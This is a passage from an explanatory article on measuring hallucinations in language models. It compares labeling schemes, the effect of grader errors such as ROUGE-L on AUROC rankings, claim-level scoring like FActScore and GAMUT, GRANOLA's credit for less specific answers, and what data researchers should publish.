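The refusal also gets the best Brier score of the five if the grader marks it incorrect. Its confidence of 0% matches the outcome exactly, so it scores 0, while the plain "2019" scores 0.0025 because its confidence was only 95%.

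Much of the disagreement comes from what each scheme sorts and what it compares it with:

| Scheme | What gets the label | What decides the label | Role of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo et al. | One answer | The model's confidence | It is the label |
| Kadavath et al., P(IK) | One question | Reference answer, over many samples | The model learns to predict the label |
| Lin et al. | A sub-task | Reference answers to all its questions | The label becomes the stated confidence |
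| Xiong et al., consistency | One answer | The model's other samples | The label serves as confidence |
| Ji and colleagues | An error | The source | None |
| Semantic entropy | A set of samples | The samples' meanings | The label measures uncertainty |
| Three-way count | One answer | Reference answer | Only refusals stand apart |
| Kim and colleagues | One question | Reference answer, over many prompts | Open doubt changes the label |

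When a paper reports "30% hallucinations", the figure may therefore be a percentage of answers, questions or statements. These percentages can differ even for the same models on the same test.

### When the grader is wrong

Most of these schemes depend on correctness labels. Even with consistency and semantic entropy, researchers need labels to test whether the score predicts mistakes. A faulty grader can therefore distort almost any result in this field.

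Many studies have graded answers by word overlap, often with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The ROUGE-L score is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer counts as correct if its score reaches a threshold, commonly 0.3 or 0.5.

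Suppose the reference is "2019" and a model writes "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019." The precision is 1/10 and the recall is 1, so the score is about 0.18 and the right answer fails. If the reference is "December 2019", the wrong answer "December 2021" scores 0.5 and passes. Exact match would reject both this wrong answer and the correct full sentence.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared word overlap and a model grader, GPT-4o-mini, with the judgments of three people on 200 answers by Mistral 7B. The model grader's agreement with people was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for word overlap. People confirmed only about 40% of the errors that word overlap reported. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often word overlap fails in ordinary use.

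The choice of grader also changed which detection method looked best. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B on real Google searches:

| Method | Graded by word overlap | Graded by a model |
|---|---|---|
| eRank, from the model's activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore, from the model's activations | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity, from token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

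Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first, and from third to first with Llama 3.1 8B. The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) explains why the ranking changes. If a grader's mistakes are random, they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but favor none. If the mistakes are related to the score under test, they unfairly favor some methods. Word overlap tends to mark long answers as wrong, and the probability of a whole answer also falls with length. A method based on that probability will therefore seem to predict errors when it is partly predicting the grader's mistakes on long answers.

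They tested this with seven graders, eight uncertainty methods, four datasets and four models. Changing only the grader changed the methods' ranking. Methods that only counted the words or characters in an answer were competitive when the grader used word overlap, but came last when the grader was a language model. The language model graders agreed best with human labels for 450 answers.

Answer length can be a real signal of error. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer, even when a model graded them. For Llama, the variation in length between samples had an average AUROC of 0.75, close to semantic entropy's 0.77. But the same study raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 by repeating the sentences in the answers four times, which added no information.

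A simple fix is to mark an answer correct if it contains every word of the reference, whatever else it says. This removes the penalty for length, but a model could pass by writing "2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021". Model graders handle such cases better, though they cost more to run and their grades can vary with the model and its instructions. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to grade answers and to estimate uncertainty could produce shared mistakes, which would make the uncertainty method look better than it is. They recommend checking any model grader against human grades before using it on a new task. They tested only questions with short answers, and longer answers are harder to grade.

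### Splitting long answers into claims

"December 2019, made by Pfizer" gets the year and month right and the company wrong, and a biography may contain dozens of such details. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split each text into short statements with one piece of information each, and calculate the share that a chosen source supports:

FActScore of a text = supported claims / all claims

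The Pfizer reply would score 2/3, assuming the source gives the month as well as the year. A model's score is the average over its texts, excluding those in which it declines to answer.

Min and colleagues had three systems from early 2023 write biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% in one by ChatGPT and 71.5% in one by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so labeling whole sentences would have hidden much of the difference between good and bad answers.

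Checking claims by hand cost about $4 per biography, and later methods automate more of the work. SAFE (2024) uses a language model to split the text into claims, search the web for each one and judge the results. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in about one pass, and FaStFact skips some searches when the checking model's confidence is already high.

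The splitting seems fairly reliable. In a manual check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misrepresented the original text and three that the model had missed. Another 13 didn't make sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary advice, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor.

Taking a claim out of its sentence can still change its meaning. "The FDA approved the vaccine for adults" becomes a broader claim without "for adults", and *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by keeping such qualifiers attached. Splitting too little also causes problems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that statements with several parts sometimes passed verification with evidence for only some of them. A checker that left the Pfizer reply whole might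 accept it because the date is right.

### What a share of supported claims drops

FActScore gives every claim the same weight. If the Pfizer reply added that Ebola is a virus and that the FDA is a US agency, its score would rise from 67% to 80%, although the reader would learn nothing more about the vaccine.

Claims also depend on each other. If the reply went on to say that Pfizer has its headquarters in New York, that claim would be true, but the reply would include it only because of the earlier mistake. Min and colleagues' annotators could label such a claim "irrelevant", so it earned no credit. A program that only looked up each claim would count it as supported.

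Leaving out refusals also affects the score. ChatGPT declined to write roughly 14% of the biographies, and counting those as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%. A model can also raise its score by writing less, since omissions don't count against it.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measures omissions by recall, the share of facts collected from retrieved documents that an answer covers. Precision is the share of the answer's own claims that the documents support. On one set of long questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked last of six models on precision (28.6%) and first on recall (44.4%). It wrote about 60 claims per answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 38, with a precision of 38.6% and a recall of 42.6%.

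To measure recall, someone has to list what the answer should contain. SAFE's developers instead used a target number of claims, based on how many a group of models typically wrote. Jafari and colleagues object that this lets the models under test influence the standard. Their own list depends on what the search retrieves, which also causes problems. On biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 13.3%. The retrieved passages probably didn't cover most of what it wrote, since a 2024 model is unlikely to have been so much less accurate than the ChatGPT of early 2023. The most common verdict by far was "not supported", which includes claims the evidence doesn't mention.

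A flat list of facts also can't express that some facts are alternatives or that their order matters. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which dishes use an ingredient. A good answer names several dishes, but no particular dish is essential. The paper's test, GAMUT, handles this with a check such as "mention at least 2 of the following", and checks the order of steps in a process separately.

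GAMUT also separates missing information from false information. With M checks met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, the score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets three of four checks scores 0.75 if it omits the fourth and 0.20 if it gets the fourth wrong. The test calculates this score separately for critical, valuable and background content, then weights the results 60%, 30% and 10%. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. The weights are a reasonable choice, but a hospital might want a much larger penalty for contradictions.

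### Right but less specific

Short answers can also be partly informative. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. Most graders would mark all three answers wrong, and semantic entropy would count them as three unrelated meanings.

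Their test, GRANOLA, compares an answer with a list of correct answers from most to least specific. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them. Its informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the position of the first match and λ sets how quickly the value falls. For the Ebola question, the list might be "December 2019", "2019" and "the late 2010s". With λ = 0.5, these are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A wrong answer or "I don't know" is worth 0.

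Yona and colleagues tested Google's 2023 PaLM 2 models on about 12,000 questions. With ordinary decoding, accepting less specific answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave specific ones. When a model instead sampled several answers and reported what they had in common, the gain was almost 20 points. For the medium-sized model, allowing "I don't know" and combining answers both cut errors from 50% to between 35% and 37%. But the model refused about 20% of the questions when it was allowed to say "I don't know", and only 7% when it combined answers.

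This suggests that the choice between answering and refusing is too narrow for many factual questions. But vague answers are easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model could answer "Russia" to a question about someone with a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about that person. GRANOLA would count the guess as accurate whenever it was right.

### The case for coarse labels

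With so many distinctions missing, it is tempting to conclude that researchers should always record more of them. But graders have to apply the labels consistently, and finer ones make that harder. Min and colleagues avoided a "partly supported" label because its meaning is subjective and annotators often disagree about it. Chen and colleagues likewise argue, citing earlier studies, that model graders are much more consistent on yes-or-no checks than on overall ratings. Their elaborate rubric ends up as a list of simple checks for this reason. (The verdicts themselves have four options, so the result isn't strictly binary.)

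Coarse labels also make better use of limited data. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points. If 2% of its 200 errors belong to a special category, that is only four answers. Another set of questions might easily produce two or eight, so a claim that one model makes twice as many such errors as another would mean very little.

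Labeling answers right or wrong also makes it easier to compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026, because weights for severity or importance tend to change from paper to paper. Counting right answers involves fewer hidden decisions too. GAMUT's weights of 60%, 30% and 10% may suit a wearable assistant but be quite wrong for legal research.

This defense is stronger for some decisions than for others. For choosing a model, the labels "right" and "wrong" are often enough, provided the models always answer, their mistakes do similar harm and the gap between them is large. If some models decline questions, a third label is worth the small extra effort. A grader that treats the models differently is a more serious danger. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, one with a bare year and the other in full sentences. If the grader rejects one in ten of the correct full-sentence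 answers, the scores are 80 and 72, and a buyer would pick the first model for its writing style, although both are equally accurate. Having people check a sample of each model's answers would fix this, but adding finer categories wouldn't.

Deciding whether to trust a single answer is harder, because the user has no correctness label. The user still has only two options, to check the answer or accept it. If checking takes one minute and a mistake would waste ten, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A user who believed the models' stated confidence would check "Probably 2021" at 45% and accept the answers at 95%. If a mistake would waste 30 minutes, the threshold falls to about 3%, and the user would check all of them, whether the stated confidence was 45% or 95%.

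But a user who accepts answers at 95% confidence would accept the flat "2021", and the other confidence scores in the table would only reassure them. They would see the mistake immediately if they read the article. For a single important answer, a source is probably more useful than a finer confidence score, at least when the user has time to read it.

### The smallest useful record

Researchers can publish coarse labels without forcing everyone else to use them. For most of the schemes, it would be enough to publish the following for each question:

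- the exact prompt, any source text, and the reference answer with its acceptable less specific versions
- the topic or sub-task
- the model version, date and sampling settings
- the full text of the first answer, ten repeats and ten answers to reworded questions, with each rewording
- the confidence stated with each answer
- the grader's verdict on each answer, with the grader's name and instructions.

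Readers can make the three-way count from the first answer and its verdict, and can calculate ECE and the Brier score if they also have the stated confidence. They can use the repeats to calculate consistency, the discrete form of semantic entropy, and a rough version of the share that P(IK) has to predict. The topics let them calculate Lin and colleagues' group accuracies, and the reworded questions let them approximate Kim and colleagues' labels. Annotators can use the source text to look for intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Others can split the full answers into claims, or regrade them if the original grader was bad.

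Storing the answers takes little space. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so 21 answers to each would make about 91,000 answers, or roughly 9 megabytes at 100 characters per answer. Generating the extra answers costs far more than storing them. Copyright or privacy may prevent some researchers from publishing source texts or answers.

Researchers can't reproduce P(True), or any method that reads a model's activations, from the text of its outputs alone. Those who have access to token probabilities should save them when they collect the outputs, because a company may later withdraw the model and leave no way to query it.
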